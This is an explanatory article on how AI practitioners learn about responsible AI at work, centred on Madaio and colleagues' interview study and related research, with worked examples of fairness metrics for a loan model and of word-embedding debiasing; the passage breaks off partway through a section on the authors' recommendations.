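# "Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job": how people who build AI learn about its harms at work

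## What did the study ask, and how was it done?

*Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job*, by Michael Madaio, Shivani Kapania and five colleagues, is an interview study of how people who build AI products learn about the harms their products can cause. The authors found that these people largely teach themselves and one another, and that the available training tends to focus on metrics, software tools and company procedure. Both learners and teachers wanted more on the social side of harm, but pressure from their organisations often made this difficult. The authors presented the paper in June 2024 at FAccT, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, and ACM FAccT's *List of accepted papers* shows that it won a best paper award.

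Responsible AI, or RAI, is work to foresee, measure and reduce the harms that AI systems cause to people, including unfair treatment of groups. It covers many topics. For *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a review of 161 studies, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) searched for work on fairness, transparency, explainability, accountability, privacy, security, accessibility and safety, among other topics. Day to day, RAI may mean comparing a model's error rates for men and women, or recruiting people to try to get harmful output from a chatbot so that its designers can fix the fault.

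An AI practitioner is anyone in industry who designs or builds AI products, including designers and product managers as well as engineers and data scientists. "RAI educator" is the study's term for anyone who has made training or learning material on responsible AI for practitioners, whether or not teaching is their job. A sociotechnical approach studies a system together with the people, institutions and history around it. For example, an engineer taking this approach to a model that scores job applicants would, as well as equalising its error rates across groups, ask who collected the data, why the groups differed to begin with, and what the employer does with the score.

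### The gap and the two questions

Madaio and colleagues were concerned by recent studies suggesting that practitioners might lack the skills to use the resources available for responsible AI work. By 2024, researchers and companies had produced many principles, playbooks and toolkits (software or document templates for this work), and governments had begun to turn such practices into guidelines and requirements. Pre-trained models made this concern more pressing, because many more people could now build a product on a model that somebody else had trained.

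Earlier researchers had studied ethics teaching in universities. Madaio and colleagues cite an analysis by Natalie Garrett, Nathan Beard and Casey Fiesler of nearly 200 courses in AI and machine learning. Only 12% of the courses had any ethics topic on the syllabus, and those left it to the last few weeks, "as time allows". Many people working in the industry may never have had the chance to take such a course. Researchers had also studied how teams use fairness toolkits and document datasets, and how their organisations help or hinder them. Surveys had found that most data scientists pick up their skills on the job, but researchers studying that learning had not looked at ethics. Some studies of practice had found practitioners teaching one another, for example designers who led sessions on responsibility at the start of a new project. Madaio and colleagues made this kind of learning their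 main subject.

"Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job" asks two research questions. The first is what practitioners are learning about responsible AI and how they are learning it. The second is what practitioners and educators find difficult about that learning and what they would like it to become. The study does not ask how many practitioners learn in a given way or whether what they learn changes the products they build, which would take a survey or an experiment to answer.

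### Participants and interviews

The authors interviewed 16 practitioners at four technology companies and 24 educators at 13 companies, universities and nonprofits. The interviewees came from 16 organisations in total, so one organisation must have had people in both groups. The practitioners worked on products in areas such as finance, education and healthcare. The educators had to have made material for people in industry rather than for university students.

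| Job role | Practitioners (16) | Educators (24) |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | 4 | 3 |
| Program manager | 3 | 4 |
| Trust and safety or RAI lead | 3 | 2 |
| Researcher | 2 | 6 |
| Data scientist | 2 | 1 |
| User experience researcher or designer | 2 | 0 |
| Curriculum lead | 0 | 3 |
| Technical writer | 0 | 3 |
| Senior executive | 0 | 2 |

Only six of the 24 educators had a job in curriculum or technical writing. Eight were engineers, program managers or data scientists, like most of the practitioners. The distinction between learners and teachers is therefore rather loose, and the interviewers also asked educators who built AI products about their own learning. Each quotation in the published text is labeled P for practitioner or E for educator, but 18 different P numbers appear for 16 practitioners. At least two speakers must have the wrong letter, so the letter alone is not a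 reliable guide to a speaker's role.

The interviews were semi-structured, so the interviewer worked from a list of questions but could follow up on interesting answers. They took about an hour on average, and participants received an average of $54 as a gift card or a donation to charity. Everyone began by describing their role and what responsible AI meant in their work. The practitioners then discussed a project in which they had dealt with responsible AI, how and why they had learned about it, which skills were easy or hard to learn, and what got in the way when they tried to apply them. The educators each described one training or resource they had made, including its audience, its goals, how they chose the topics, and how they checked whether people had learned from it. At the end, practitioners described an ideal learning experience, and educators could name things they would like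 to teach but did not know how to.

Before each interview, the researchers suggested that participants keep confidential information to themselves, and afterwards they removed company names from the transcripts. This sensibly protects people who are talking about their employers, but readers cannot tell whose training a participant is criticising, and participants may have held back detail about internal courses.

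### From transcripts to themes

The authors analysed the 40 transcripts using reflexive thematic analysis, a method that Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke first set out in 2006. The researcher reads the transcripts closely, then attaches a short label, called a code, to each passage that bears on the research question. Each code captures a single idea. The researcher then groups the codes into provisional themes, checks these against one another and against the full set of transcripts, and revises and names them before writing up. A theme is broader than a code. The University of Auckland's *Answers to frequently asked questions about thematic analysis* defines it as a recurring pattern across the data, clustered around one organising idea.

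All seven authors coded at least two transcripts each, and they met regularly to discuss the codes and the assumptions behind them. They then grouped the codes into clusters on a shared digital whiteboard and settled disagreements in group discussion, repeating this for several weeks. One of the resulting themes was "quantifiable and technical solutions are prioritized over other forms of knowledge". One educator's remark about framing fairness for engineers "as an optimization problem" is probably the sort of passage that went into it. A remark like that gets its own code, and the theme is the authors' judgement about what many such codes have in common.

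Braun and Clarke intend the analysis to depend on the researcher's judgement. In some other versions of thematic analysis, several people independently apply a fixed list of codes and then calculate how often they agreed. Braun and Clarke do not believe there is a single correct coding, so they think a high score shows only that two people have learned to code in the same way. In *Supporting best practice in reflexive thematic analysis reporting in Palliative Medicine* (2024), they call the researcher's subjectivity a resource for the research. They also object to the common phrase that themes "emerge" from data, since researchers make them. Madaio and colleagues accordingly give no agreement score. Another team with the same transcripts might well have produced different themes.

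The Auckland guide to the method warns against patterns that map directly onto the interview questions, and against mistaking a topic for a theme. Madaio and colleagues sort their findings into learning pathways, orientations and aspirations. Their interview guide has one block of questions on how people learned and another on their aspirations, so the first and third headings look more like topics, which is a small complaint by the method's own standards. The finding about orientations, meaning how training material frames responsible AI, matches no interview question. It is the most interpretive part of the paper and probably the most original.

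The interview method also explains why the findings contain so few numbers. Madaio and colleagues write "some participants", "many participants" and occasionally "the majority", but these phrases cannot be read as rates, for a reason the University of Auckland guide explains. Suppose that 12 of 20 men in an interview study express some view. In a survey, the other eight would have seen the same option and not chosen it. In an interview, the subject may never have come up with them, so we cannot infer what they think. Even an exact count would describe 40 people chosen for their experience, not a random sample of the industry. The finding that most participants learned about responsible AI on the job is therefore good evidence that such learning happens and is familiar to people like these, but it does not show how common it is among AI practitioners.

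### Who is in the sample

Forty participants is a respectable number for an interview study. The 106 interview studies that Deng and colleagues counted in their review had an average of 27, and the Auckland guide recommends 30 or more for a large project. The makeup of the sample is a harder issue than its size.

To take part, practitioners had to report some experience of responsible AI in their work, such as testing a model's fairness or handling privacy in a generative model. As the authors acknowledge, this may have drawn in people who already cared about the subject. It probably most affected the picture of practitioners as self-motivated learners, since an engineer who sat through one compulsory course and forgot it had little reason to volunteer. Researchers studied such unmotivated practitioners only later, for example in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025). However, participants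 did not need to have learned about responsible AI on the job. Somebody who had learned it all at university could have taken part, so the entry condition does not explain why workplace learning is prominent in the participants' accounts.

Thirty-five of the 40 participants were in the United States. The US is also the most common source of participants in the wider field, although Deng and colleagues give conflicting figures in their review. In one passage, about 80% of studies include American participants, and in another, 38% recruited there. Only nine of the 161 studies included anyone from Asia. The mostly American sample could affect what the interviews found as well as how widely the findings apply. According to the same review, practitioners in Europe often trace their awareness of responsible AI to EU regulation, especially the data protection law GDPR, while those in the US and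 Britain usually came to it through company policy and public debate. A mostly American sample would therefore tend to make employers look like a more important source of learning, and the law a less important one, than a European sample would.

Madaio and colleagues found participants by emailing people in their own professional networks, posting on mailing lists and social media, and snowball sampling, in which participants suggest others. These are common ways to recruit busy professionals, but they tend to reach people in the same circles. The paper does not say how many of the 40 participants worked at any one organisation, so readers cannot tell how many were the researchers' own colleagues. Nearly all were technology workers. Two were at nonprofits, and two were at a university but spoke about earlier jobs in industry. Only six of the 16 practitioners were software engineers or data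 scientists, which is few given how much training is designed for engineers. All the evidence comes from interviews, as the researchers did not analyse the training material itself.

### The authors' own position

All seven authors were researchers at a large technology company when they did the work or when they published it. The conference lists five of them at Google Research: Madaio, Rida Qadri, Ding Wang, Andrew Zaldivar and Remi Denton. By then, Kapania was at Carnegie Mellon University and Lauren Wilcox was at eBay.

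Many of the authors had helped build the kinds of resources they write about, and several had advised product teams or run training sessions. Madaio is a co-author of the paper on Fairlearn, a software package for assessing and improving the fairness of AI systems. Zaldivar is a co-author of the papers on Model Cards and Data Cards, which are templates for documenting models and datasets. All three come up in the interviews as toolkits that educators build courses around, and the authors argue that such courses can limit learners to what the toolkit's makers thought relevant.

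Madaio and colleagues disclose all this except the names of the individual tools. They chose a reflexive method partly to examine how their position as industry researchers shaped their reading of the interviews. This is good practice by the method's standards but apparently uncommon. Braun and Clarke reviewed 20 papers and found very little discussion of the researchers' own standpoint.

The authors helped to make toolkits of the kind they criticise, which makes their criticism harder to dismiss, and outsiders would have struggled to reach many of the participants. But the authors also favour sociotechnical training and argue for it at length, and they report that participants, some of whom they reached through their own contacts, want more of it. That may well be true, but it is also the result that a like-minded circle would be most likely to give. This is less of a concern for the educators'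 complaints about budgets and time. A follow-up study, *The Conduit by which Change Happens* (Solyst, Wilcox and Madaio, 2025), does not resolve this concern, because two of its three authors are the same. It is based on workshops with 21 people, all of them again RAI educators in industry.

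## How do people who build AI learn about responsible AI at work?

Madaio and colleagues identify three pathways by which practitioners learn about responsible AI. Some adapt what they know from earlier study or jobs. Many search for material on their own while working, which the researchers call information foraging. Many also learn from other people, including colleagues, users and communities that a system affects, and some teach others while still learning themselves.

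Most interview participants had learned about responsible AI on the job. Some employers required training, but many practitioners said they learned out of their own interest. Deng and colleagues call this learning a "growing phenomenon", but a single round of interviews cannot show whether it is growing.

### Knowledge from earlier study and jobs

Some participants had learned about ethics at university, in subjects such as design, philosophy of technology, social psychology and medical ethics. Hardly any had learned about it in a computer science course, either because they took a different degree or because their computer science courses didn't cover it. Others drew on previous jobs, usually in other industries, such as work on data privacy for a city government or data ethics in education.

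"Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job" focuses on learning at work, so it includes little about what these people had already learned, but it reports that applying that knowledge in a new role was a challenge. Informed consent illustrates the difficulty. Someone trained in medical ethics knows a good deal about it, but while a doctor can ask a patient before an operation, a team that trains a model on millions of images from the web has no obvious way to ask the people who made them.

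This pathway probably also spreads knowledge unevenly within a team. If people mostly learn ethics through design and social science degrees, the designers and researchers will tend to know about it and the engineers who train the models will not. Deng and colleagues cite 16 papers, including the 2024 study, to support creating opportunities to learn on the job, because formal education cannot teach everything the work requires.

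### Foraging for material

One practitioner reported being entirely self-taught, saying "everything I know about [R]AI, I just learned on the job". Participants looked inside their companies for training videos, professional development courses, talks, best-practice guides and educational games. Outside, they found online courses and bootcamps, and read research papers on fairness or interpretability (how to explain what a model does). Some read books on algorithmic bias, such as Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* and Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology*. They also searched social media for articles and first-hand accounts of systems that had failed or hurt people.

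Foraging lets practitioners start learning on the day a problem comes up and choose material that fits their product. Madaio and colleagues accept that it can help people make sense of an unfamiliar field, but participants also described several problems with it.

Many were anxious about whether they could trust what they found. One program manager wanted to know who regularly published digestible updates, and wished for "an authorized dealer of information" to avoid taking a course with no grounding in research. Other participants also hoped for "authoritative" sources, but the authors were unsure what would make a source authoritative. The worry is reasonable. RAi's *landscape analysis of responsible AI educational resource*, a review of British teaching material, also includes the provider's credibility among its four criteria.

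The same program manager relied heavily on Twitter and on academic "influencers" whose posts circulated widely. Somebody who learns this way sees what their contacts share and what the platform promotes, which may leave out the most important topics. For instance, a credit model that gives one group slightly worse terms may well do more harm than an offensive chatbot reply, but the reply is easier to share as a screenshot.

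Searching also takes some prior knowledge. One educator said their company now used the term "responsible AI" for its material but had earlier used "fairness" and, the educator thought, "human-centered ML" (machine learning). The educator suspected that a newcomer would not know which term to search for. Such a person could easily conclude that the company had nothing on the subject. This looks like the easiest problem with foraging to fix, since a company can index the same material under all the old names.

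People are harder to help when they do not know there is something else to look for. Madaio and colleagues suspect that disciplinary divisions make this worse, because people look for and find material that appeals to their own profession. An engineer who searches for "fairness metrics" will get formulas and code, and may never learn that sociologists have written about the same problem.

### Learning from users and the public

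A product manager first came across responsible AI through Lensa, an app that turned users' selfies into AI-generated portraits. People were posting their portraits all over Instagram, while artists protested that the developers of the underlying model had trained it on their work without acknowledgement. A relative of the manager who was in the field spoke out against the app online, which got the manager thinking about people who "helped build this that didn't consent to their art being used".

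The manager learned this largely by chance, and a colleague with no artists in the family might have seen only the portraits. Ordinary user research could also have missed the complaint, because it came from artists, and a company that interviewed only Lensa's users might not have met any.

Several other participants learned mainly from users. One in a user-facing role described talking to people about their problems with a product, and another talked to clinicians in a pilot programme to see how they would use a product. Madaio and colleagues warn that this approach may favour issues raised by the largest or highest-paying customers over those of the communities that a technology hurts most. They base the warning on earlier research, not on participants' reports, but the clinician example shows how this could happen, because patients are the ones who suffer if a medical product is wrong,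 and a pilot with clinicians may not include them.

### Colleagues who teach one another

Participants learned from colleagues mostly informally, through casual conversations, team chats and word of mouth. Many also taught while they were still learning. After one passed on what their group had learned, "everybody just started turning to me basically". Others set up reading groups, newsletters or Slack groups for their teams, and one started a community of practice, a group whose members do similar work and share what they know about it. Some also taught people senior to them. One had to explain to their company's founders why a model's output was racist.

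Some of these groups include people from more than one employer. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute cites All Tech Is Human as an example of an informal network where practitioners share insights and support.

Informal teaching reaches people who would never look for a course, but its quality depends heavily on the volunteer. Informal teachers have probably found much of their material by searching for it themselves, so they will pass on any gaps in it to their colleagues.

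Solyst and colleagues looked more closely at interpersonal learning in their workshops with educators. They presented the results at CHI 2025, a conference on human-computer interaction, and describe the study as the first empirical investigation of how people learn about responsible AI from one another at work. They found that people learn during key phases of responsible AI work, including when they reflect critically on the impacts a system might have and when they work out together how to put responsible AI principles into practice.

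Suppose a company's principles call for fair products, and one of its teams is building a tool to rank job applicants. The team has to decide what fairness would mean for this tool. As they argue about it, a designer may learn what the model can and cannot measure, and an engineer may learn why some applicants have gaps in their employment.

Solyst and colleagues also found a significant gap between this kind of interpersonal learning and current approaches to learning about responsible AI. For example, an employee who watches a training video alone doesn't get to argue with colleagues. The researchers identified both barriers to interpersonal learning and supports for it.

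The 2024 interviews had already revealed several barriers to learning at work. People have little spare time to help others learn, and their employers may give them little reason to. They also disagree about values. One educator said that engineers get better at software by learning from people with decades in the industry, but that responsible AI is "really values-laden" and colleagues will have different ideas of what is right.

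Madaio and colleagues recommend mentoring but see two risks in it. People whose values differ may not learn from one another, and people who learn only from mentors who share their values may reproduce the industry's existing norms. It is difficult to reduce both risks at once, because a mentor with similar values is easier to learn from but less likely to question how the learner's team does things.

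Power also matters, because discussion stops if, as one educator put it, "you have a team lead who just shuts everyone down". Many participants wanted to learn how to raise concerns with a manager, and educators found this hard to teach. Communication researchers use the term "moral-mum effect" for employees' reluctance to raise ethical objections at work, especially with people above them. The same researchers have found that employees speak up more readily when their leaders talk about ethics.

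### Persuading colleagues

For *RAI Advocacy* (2025), Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 22 employees who described themselves as advocates for responsible AI. Sixteen worked at the same large technology company as two of the authors, who reasoned that people hesitate to discuss difficult colleagues or indifferent leaders with outsiders. The other six worked elsewhere and raised very similar concerns, which is some evidence that the findings apply beyond one company. However, those six were recruited through snowball sampling, and all 22 were in the United States or Canada.

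Only eight of the advocates had responsible AI in their job descriptions. Another six trained or advised product teams as volunteers, and the other eight raised the subject when it came up in their ordinary work. Duran and colleagues drew 14 strategies from 184 interview excerpts and matched them to five challenges.

| Challenge | Strategies |
|---|---|
| Colleagues are unaware of responsible AI | Speak up when a relevant topic arises; use real examples as warnings; build an audience and adapt to it |
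| Colleagues do not see how it applies to their product | Show its business value; point to existing policies and practices; appeal to beliefs they already hold |
| Colleagues see advocates as opponents | Set a tone of partnership; stress shared goals; avoid the language of responsible AI; talk through how a system could go wrong |
| It is unclear whether a product raises concerns | Gather views from people with different expertise; present information in short, concrete formats |
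| It is unclear how to address the concerns | Aim for small, practical gains; draw on personal networks |

Some of this is teaching. One advocate told a product team that its decision not to run AI on confidential emails already reduced harm by protecting people's privacy. Many such teams had thought of responsible AI as extra work, and the advocate wanted them to see that they were already doing some of it. Another advocate found that company-wide resources left teams with a lot of questions, so it often made more sense to spend an afternoon writing a page for the particular team. This suggests that better search terms would only partly solve the problems with foraging, because even people who find the official material may need somebody to explain how it applies to their work.

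Other strategies are closer to office politics. One advocate showed executives a table with 50 rows that rated the company's work as "crawl", "walk" or "run". Every row was red and rated "crawl". When the executives asked for "walk", the advocate could tell them how many people and how much time that would take. Where a company had a responsible AI policy, advocates could point to it, but many preferred not to invoke it directly if something gentler would work. One compared policy to a hammer that is best used lightly at first.

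Advocates sometimes avoided the term "responsible AI". One talked to product teams about good user experience instead. Another, when the vocabulary seemed to annoy a group, asked them to imagine three things going wrong in a year's time and work out how to make them less likely. This may well produce a better product, but colleagues might not learn the term their company uses to label its training material, which would make it harder for them to learn more on their own.

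Networks helped most when nobody had an answer yet. One advocate had built a community around responsible AI inside their company. When the company began shipping generative AI features and teams had to go through unfamiliar review processes, the members worked out together what to do and passed on what they learned. This is much like the collective sense-making that Solyst and colleagues describe.

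Duran and colleagues interviewed the advocates but not the people they were trying to persuade. The interviews therefore show which strategies advocates use and believe in, but not how much the advocates' coworkers learned or whether the products improved.

The study is stronger on the strain that responsible AI work puts on the people who do it. Advocates did much of this work on top of a full job, and they cared about it personally, so setbacks hurt more. One said that being repeatedly refused resources damaged their self-esteem. Another had worked with their managers on a presentation to an executive about why customers cared about responsible AI. The executive took it as an accusation that the technology was racist and kept returning to race. The same advocate had found that stories from their own life could help get a message across, but telling such stories also exposed advocates to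 slights and to having their identity used against them.

One advocate's leaders said they loved responsible AI, but the company's formal objectives did not include it and people got little recognition for working on it. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* cites several earlier studies with similar findings, in which individuals met pushback from leadership and the industry's fast, profit-driven pace discouraged practitioners from doing the work.

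Several advocates doubted whether they could keep going, and some became choosier about whom they worked with. One had found it draining to deal with people who did not care, and now focused mainly on those who cared most. This is a sensible use of limited time, but if many advocates do the same, the colleagues who most need to learn about responsible AI will often have nobody trying to teach them.

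## What does the training teach, and what do learners and teachers find missing?

People who search for training material on their own learn what responsible AI is partly from how the material frames it. Madaio and colleagues call this framing an orientation and found two main ones. The computational orientation treats responsible AI as something to calculate and optimise, and the procedural orientation treats it as the correct use of toolkits and company review processes. Many educators had doubts about the courses they were building.

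### Fairness as a calculation

One of the skills that educators most commonly taught was comparing a model's performance across demographic groups. An invented example shows how this works. A bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan. In group A, 100 applicants are creditworthy, meaning that they would repay, and the model approves 90 of them. Group B also has 100 creditworthy applicants, but the model approves only 70. The true positive rate is the share of creditworthy applicants whom the model approves:

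true positive rate = creditworthy applicants approved ÷ all creditworthy applicants

The rate is 90% for group A and 70% for group B. Equal opportunity, a common fairness criterion, requires the two rates to be equal or nearly equal.

This is easy to teach to engineers, who already evaluate models with similar arithmetic. It fits in a Jupyter notebook, a document that combines text and runnable code, and it is easy to mark because software can check the one right answer. One educator said they could borrow this kind of marking from other technical courses, and that "stuff that's technical is much easier to assess". For other skills, educators fell back on course evaluations, which one called "anecdotal", or on testimonials from learners.

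Someone has to choose which groups the calculation compares, and a bank that compares only men with women may miss a problem that affects only older women. To choose well, practitioners need to know something about the society they are working in. One educator said practitioners might have to ask what "the hierarchy of privilege" looks like in a particular community. Madaio and colleagues found that even the group comparison was difficult to teach because educators shied away from such questions.

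The label "creditworthy" may also be unfair. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. If it used to refuse most applicants from group B, it has few records of how they repay, and its labels for that group may be poor. The true positive rate would then measure how well the model matches flawed labels.

The bank could also close the gap by approving only 70 of the creditworthy applicants in group A. This would help nobody in group B, but software that checked only the gap would mark the answer correct. The exercise also leaves out whether the bank should offer this loan at all. If the interest is ruinous, approving more people in group B could hurt them.

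For generative models, educators taught adversarial testing, which means trying to provoke harmful output. The learning goals often focused more on how to run such a test than on who should take part and why. The choice of testers matters because they can only report problems they recognise, so a team that speaks only English will probably not discover that a chatbot is abusive in Tamil.

Educators said they chose this approach to suit engineers, but it was also common in training for non-technical people. Several participants thought that learners first had to understand how AI works, though one added that this meant only "at a very basic level". This is reasonable, because a designer who does not know that models learn from past decisions will struggle to see how past discrimination could get into a model. It is less clear why that designer would need to calculate a true positive rate.

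### The word-embedding exercise

One educator asked learners to re-implement a research paper on removing gender bias from word embeddings. An embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and gives similar vectors to words that people use in similar ways. Since the numbers come from human writing, "nurse" may end up closer to "she" than to "he". A common way to remove this bias is to find a direction in the numbers that separates male words from female ones, and then subtract that direction from words that ought to be neutral:

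new vector = w − (w · g) g

Here w is the word's original vector and g is the gender direction, scaled to length 1. w · g measures how far the word leans in that direction. After the subtraction, "nurse" does not lean either way.

The educator worried that learners would conclude that "we can solve gender bias by just doing some linear algebra". Madaio and colleagues call this technosolutionism, the belief that technical fixes can solve fundamental social problems. The subtraction does not change who becomes a nurse, or what an employer does with software built on the embedding. But the educator also thought that without such training, "people probably wouldn't even care about it at all".

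Both could be true, since some engineers may enjoy the exercise and go on to read about gender and language, while others may decide that the problem is solved. The educator's defence is strongest if the only alternative is no training. But if the employer allowed enough time, a teacher could keep the exercise and add a discussion of where the bias came from and what the method cannot fix.

Another educator wanted to work ethics more naturally into technical courses, without letting it "overtake the actual technical concepts". Madaio and colleagues interpret this as anxiety about which values a course puts first. A simpler explanation may be that engineers who sign up to learn machine learning will lose patience if the course turns out to be about something else.

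### Toolkits and company procedure

Courses that focused on procedure taught people to use fairness toolkits, such as Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, or documentation templates, such as Datasheets and Model Cards. Many educators also built training around their company's own principles and review processes. One educator compared responsible AI work to software teams' short daily meetings, where the objective is "did we do the process?" rather than an outcome, such as the number of mitigations produced.

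The same educator gave the best argument for teaching procedure: "practices are the most tangible thing that exist inside of a business". Employees mostly experience a company's values through what it makes them do. A principle such as "be fair" has little effect on an engineer until the product has to pass a review. Another educator said a colleague had found that employees said they had heard of the company's AI principles but could not name or explain even one. The company made games and challenges to help. This is a modest aim, but people are unlikely to apply principles they cannot name.

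The review by Deng and colleagues offers some support for this view. Before 2022, researchers consistently found that practitioners knew little about toolkits for fairness and interpretability. Since 2023, researchers have found many practitioners using and adapting these toolkits, and practitioners have praised them because they don't have to build everything from scratch. The review also cites Voria and colleagues, who found that fairness testing had become "habitual" for some developers, especially where their organisations supported learning about and adopting toolkits.

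Learners trained on tools and policies may see only the harms that those tools and policies cover. One educator wanted more on making systems accountable to the public, including giving the public a say in how the systems operate. A company has little reason to put this in its own review process. The educator who ran the word-embedding exercise described company training on principles as "this very weird sanitized version of ethics". But the educator was "extremely ambivalent" about it, because companies build the technology and somebody has to get their developers to follow some set of values.

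Many of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed report that existing tools concentrate on a model's outputs and give little help with earlier stages, such as labelling data and deciding what problem the model should solve. In the loan example, a toolkit could find the 20-point gap but would not help much with the doubtful label. Even finding the gap requires demographic data to sort the applicants into groups, and lenders face limits on collecting and using that data. A course built around a toolkit will tend to leave out the same things unless the teacher adds them.

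In several studies in the review, practitioners also feared that their responsible AI work was turning into box-ticking, though they blamed a shortage of time and staff more than the training.

### What participants wanted to learn

Participants wanted to get better at foreseeing harm early, while a design is still easy to change. One educator hoped to "shift away from the technical components and more on the social, cultural components". Some already used case studies of AI harms from different fields to help learners see how a model might affect the larger system around it. Others advised product teams directly, or used value-sensitive design, a method in which designers work out from the start whom a technology will affect and what those people care about. AI teams may already be starting to consider harm earlier. Deng and colleagues point to studies from 2024 and 2025 in which many teams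 considered possible bias while still defining the problem, something earlier researchers had often found teams neglected.

Participants also wanted to learn how to work with communities that AI affects. This means building relationships and listening over time, which one educator described as "just sitting at the same table basically". Typical training did not cover this, and when it dealt with outsiders, it usually treated them as adversarial testers or user research subjects, whose role was to find faults in a product. People in those roles can report that a loan application form is confusing, but nobody is likely to ask them whether the bank should automate loan decisions.

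Training engineers to work with communities would not be enough on its own, because they might still have no budget or permission to do it. According to Deng and colleagues, companies usually involve users late, after settling the core features, and often struggle to recruit people from marginalised groups.

Learners and educators also wanted training to help with difficult conversations at work. One program manager, who did not feel ready to correct colleagues' misconceptions, asked, "How do you start a conversation about responsible AI?" An educator distinguished knowing about bias from being able to say how you feel about "this thing I'm being asked to build". The same educator mentioned the choice of target variable, the quantity a model learns to predict. For example, a bank could train its model to predict who will repay or who will bring in the most profit, and colleagues may disagree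 about which is right. Educators wanted learners to notice such differences in values and negotiate them. Learners also wanted to know how to make a business case to managers, a strategy that experienced advocates use.

Finally, practitioners felt unprepared to apply general principles to their own products. They asked for real examples and for case studies from their own field, and some wanted training for particular countries. Staff at a bank in India, for instance, might need to compare approval rates by caste, which a course designed in California could easily leave out. In the wider literature, Deng and colleagues found more than 100 papers in which researchers described responsible AI tools, policies or processes as too abstract for real development work.

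Learners and educators disagreed about how specific the guidance should be. One educator summed up their learners' requests as "just tell me what the thing is so that I can do it". Educators said there was no quick guide, because the answer depends on the product and the people it affects, and they worried that detailed instructions would encourage box-ticking. One thought that what learners need "is not what they want". That is probably too strong for some learners, since many practitioners also hoped to handle new cases by themselves. Detailed case studies might satisfy both sides, because they show how somebody reached a decision without giving learners a rule to copy.

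### Is there too much technical teaching?

The evidence for the two orientations is what people said about training, partly because Madaio and colleagues could not get some of the material. Educators know the courses they made, so there is little reason to doubt that computational and procedural courses exist, but it is less certain that they dominate. The findings on orientations quote ten people, all labelled as educators, and one of them gave the doubts about word embeddings, the remark about marking and the phrase "sanitized version of ethics". Researchers could analyse course documents to check how typical these views are. In universities, where syllabuses are easier to get, Raji and co-authors found that the wording of technology ethics courses may favour "hard" computing skills over "soft" ones from the humanities. This fits the interviews, although company courses could differ.

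Whether there is too much technical teaching also depends on what practitioners already know. The review by Deng and colleagues offers evidence on this. They looked for peer-reviewed studies of people in industry that used interviews, surveys, workshops or similar methods. Starting from 45 papers they already knew, they searched computer science databases and journals in other fields, then followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. They ended up with 161 papers, published between 2019 and August 2025. Two team members recorded each paper's methods and findings, and the whole team helped group them into themes.

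In more than 120 of these 161 papers, researchers found that practitioners often lacked expertise or training, even when responsible AI was part of their job. The gaps were both technical and sociotechnical. This is a count of papers, so it does not mean that three quarters of practitioners lack training. The review is not completely independent of the 2024 interview study, which is one of the 161 papers, but one paper makes little difference to the count.

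Many of the technical gaps concern the fairness metrics that training is supposed to emphasise. Interviewers found in 2021, and again in 2025, that people who wanted to use fairness toolkits often did not understand how equal opportunity differs from disparate impact, which compares the share of all applicants approved in each group. The difference matters in the loan example. Suppose the bank has raised group B's true positive rate to 90%, and the model refuses everyone who is not creditworthy.

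| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 150 | 300 |
| Creditworthy applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Approved | 90 | 90 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 90% |
| Share of all applicants approved | 60% | 30% |

The model is now perfectly fair under equal opportunity but not under disparate impact, because it approves applicants from group B at half the rate of group A. Equal opportunity may be the better test if the bank's labels are sound. But if group B has fewer "creditworthy" applicants because banks refused to lend to them in the past, the gap in approval rates is a warning. An engineer has to understand the history of lending as well as the arithmetic to choose between the metrics.

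Without that understanding, people misuse the tools. Balayn and co-authors found in 2023 that many practitioners ran every metric in a toolkit without knowing what each one meant, then tried to justify their models with the ones they picked. In a 2022 study by Deng and co-authors, participants tried to reduce bias by removing or ignoring a person's sex in the data. This often fails because a model can infer sex from other details, such as a history of part-time work. If the bank deletes the information, it also cannot compare men with women.

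Technical teaching therefore looks too shallow as well as too narrow. Learners may be able to calculate a metric without knowing when to use it. Some of the educators Madaio and colleagues interviewed seem to have recognized this. They wanted courses to progress to harder topics, such as how to weigh fairness testing against privacy, but felt pressure to keep training short. Replacing technical content with social content would make courses less narrow but leave the technical teaching even shallower. Madaio and colleagues do not propose this, but they do object to teaching the two separately, and the table above illustrates why.

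The gaps may also exist because many of the practitioners in the review had never had any training. The review does not separate those who took a course and learned little from those who never took one. Even a basic exercise on true positive rates would help the second group.

Generative AI makes the basic exercise less useful because teams need to decide what would count as harm before they can calculate anything. A loan model gives a yes or no, and the bank can later check some of its decisions against who repaid. A chatbot can produce endless replies, often with no single correct one, and it may be unclear which groups a reply affects. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners struggle even to define fair output for such systems, and that designers and policy staff find them harder to understand than earlier models.

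## What do the authors recommend, and does it work?

Many educators already preferred to teach live classes in small groups, especially for social questions. One found it easier to discuss in person why gender discrimination is wrong, because learners can answer back, which they can't do with a text. A live teacher can also help someone who is stuck, or "go off script" and talk about their own experience. Learners also feel more obliged to attend a live class.

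Employers tended to want courses that many people could take quickly. One educator said, "self-study scales, that's the main asset of it". Another had to design an exercise that anyone could finish in 45 minutes to an hour with little preparation. A third "optimized for speed" and considered a five-minute video that people could watch before getting back to their jobs. Some educators compromised by offering the same material in several lengths.

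The educators' own jobs were also unstable. Companies laid off some educators and merged the teams of others into different teams. One educator came to feel that making learning material was "not my job anymore", and many others had only ever done it as a side project. Madaio and colleagues suggest that this may reflect underinvestment in responsible AI education.

The same pressures help explain why learners asked for exact instructions when educators wanted to teach judgement. Some learners had to get a product through their company's AI review, and they would understandably want to know what the reviewers would accept. A company could meet part of this demand by writing clearer review forms, which would leave more of the course for questions that can't be settled on a form.

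### Joining the social and the technical

Madaio and colleagues recommend that educators start with the learning objectives, which state what learners should be able to do by the end. In the courses they heard about, the objectives often emphasised technical goals or listed social goals separately, which could let engineers skip the social part. A combined objective might be for learners to choose between equal opportunity and disparate impact for a particular bank's loan model, and to defend the choice using the history of lending in that area.

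The researchers suggest teaching such objectives through case studies, scenarios and problem-based learning, in which learners work on a realistic problem and learn what they need as they go. These methods put a harm in its historical setting.

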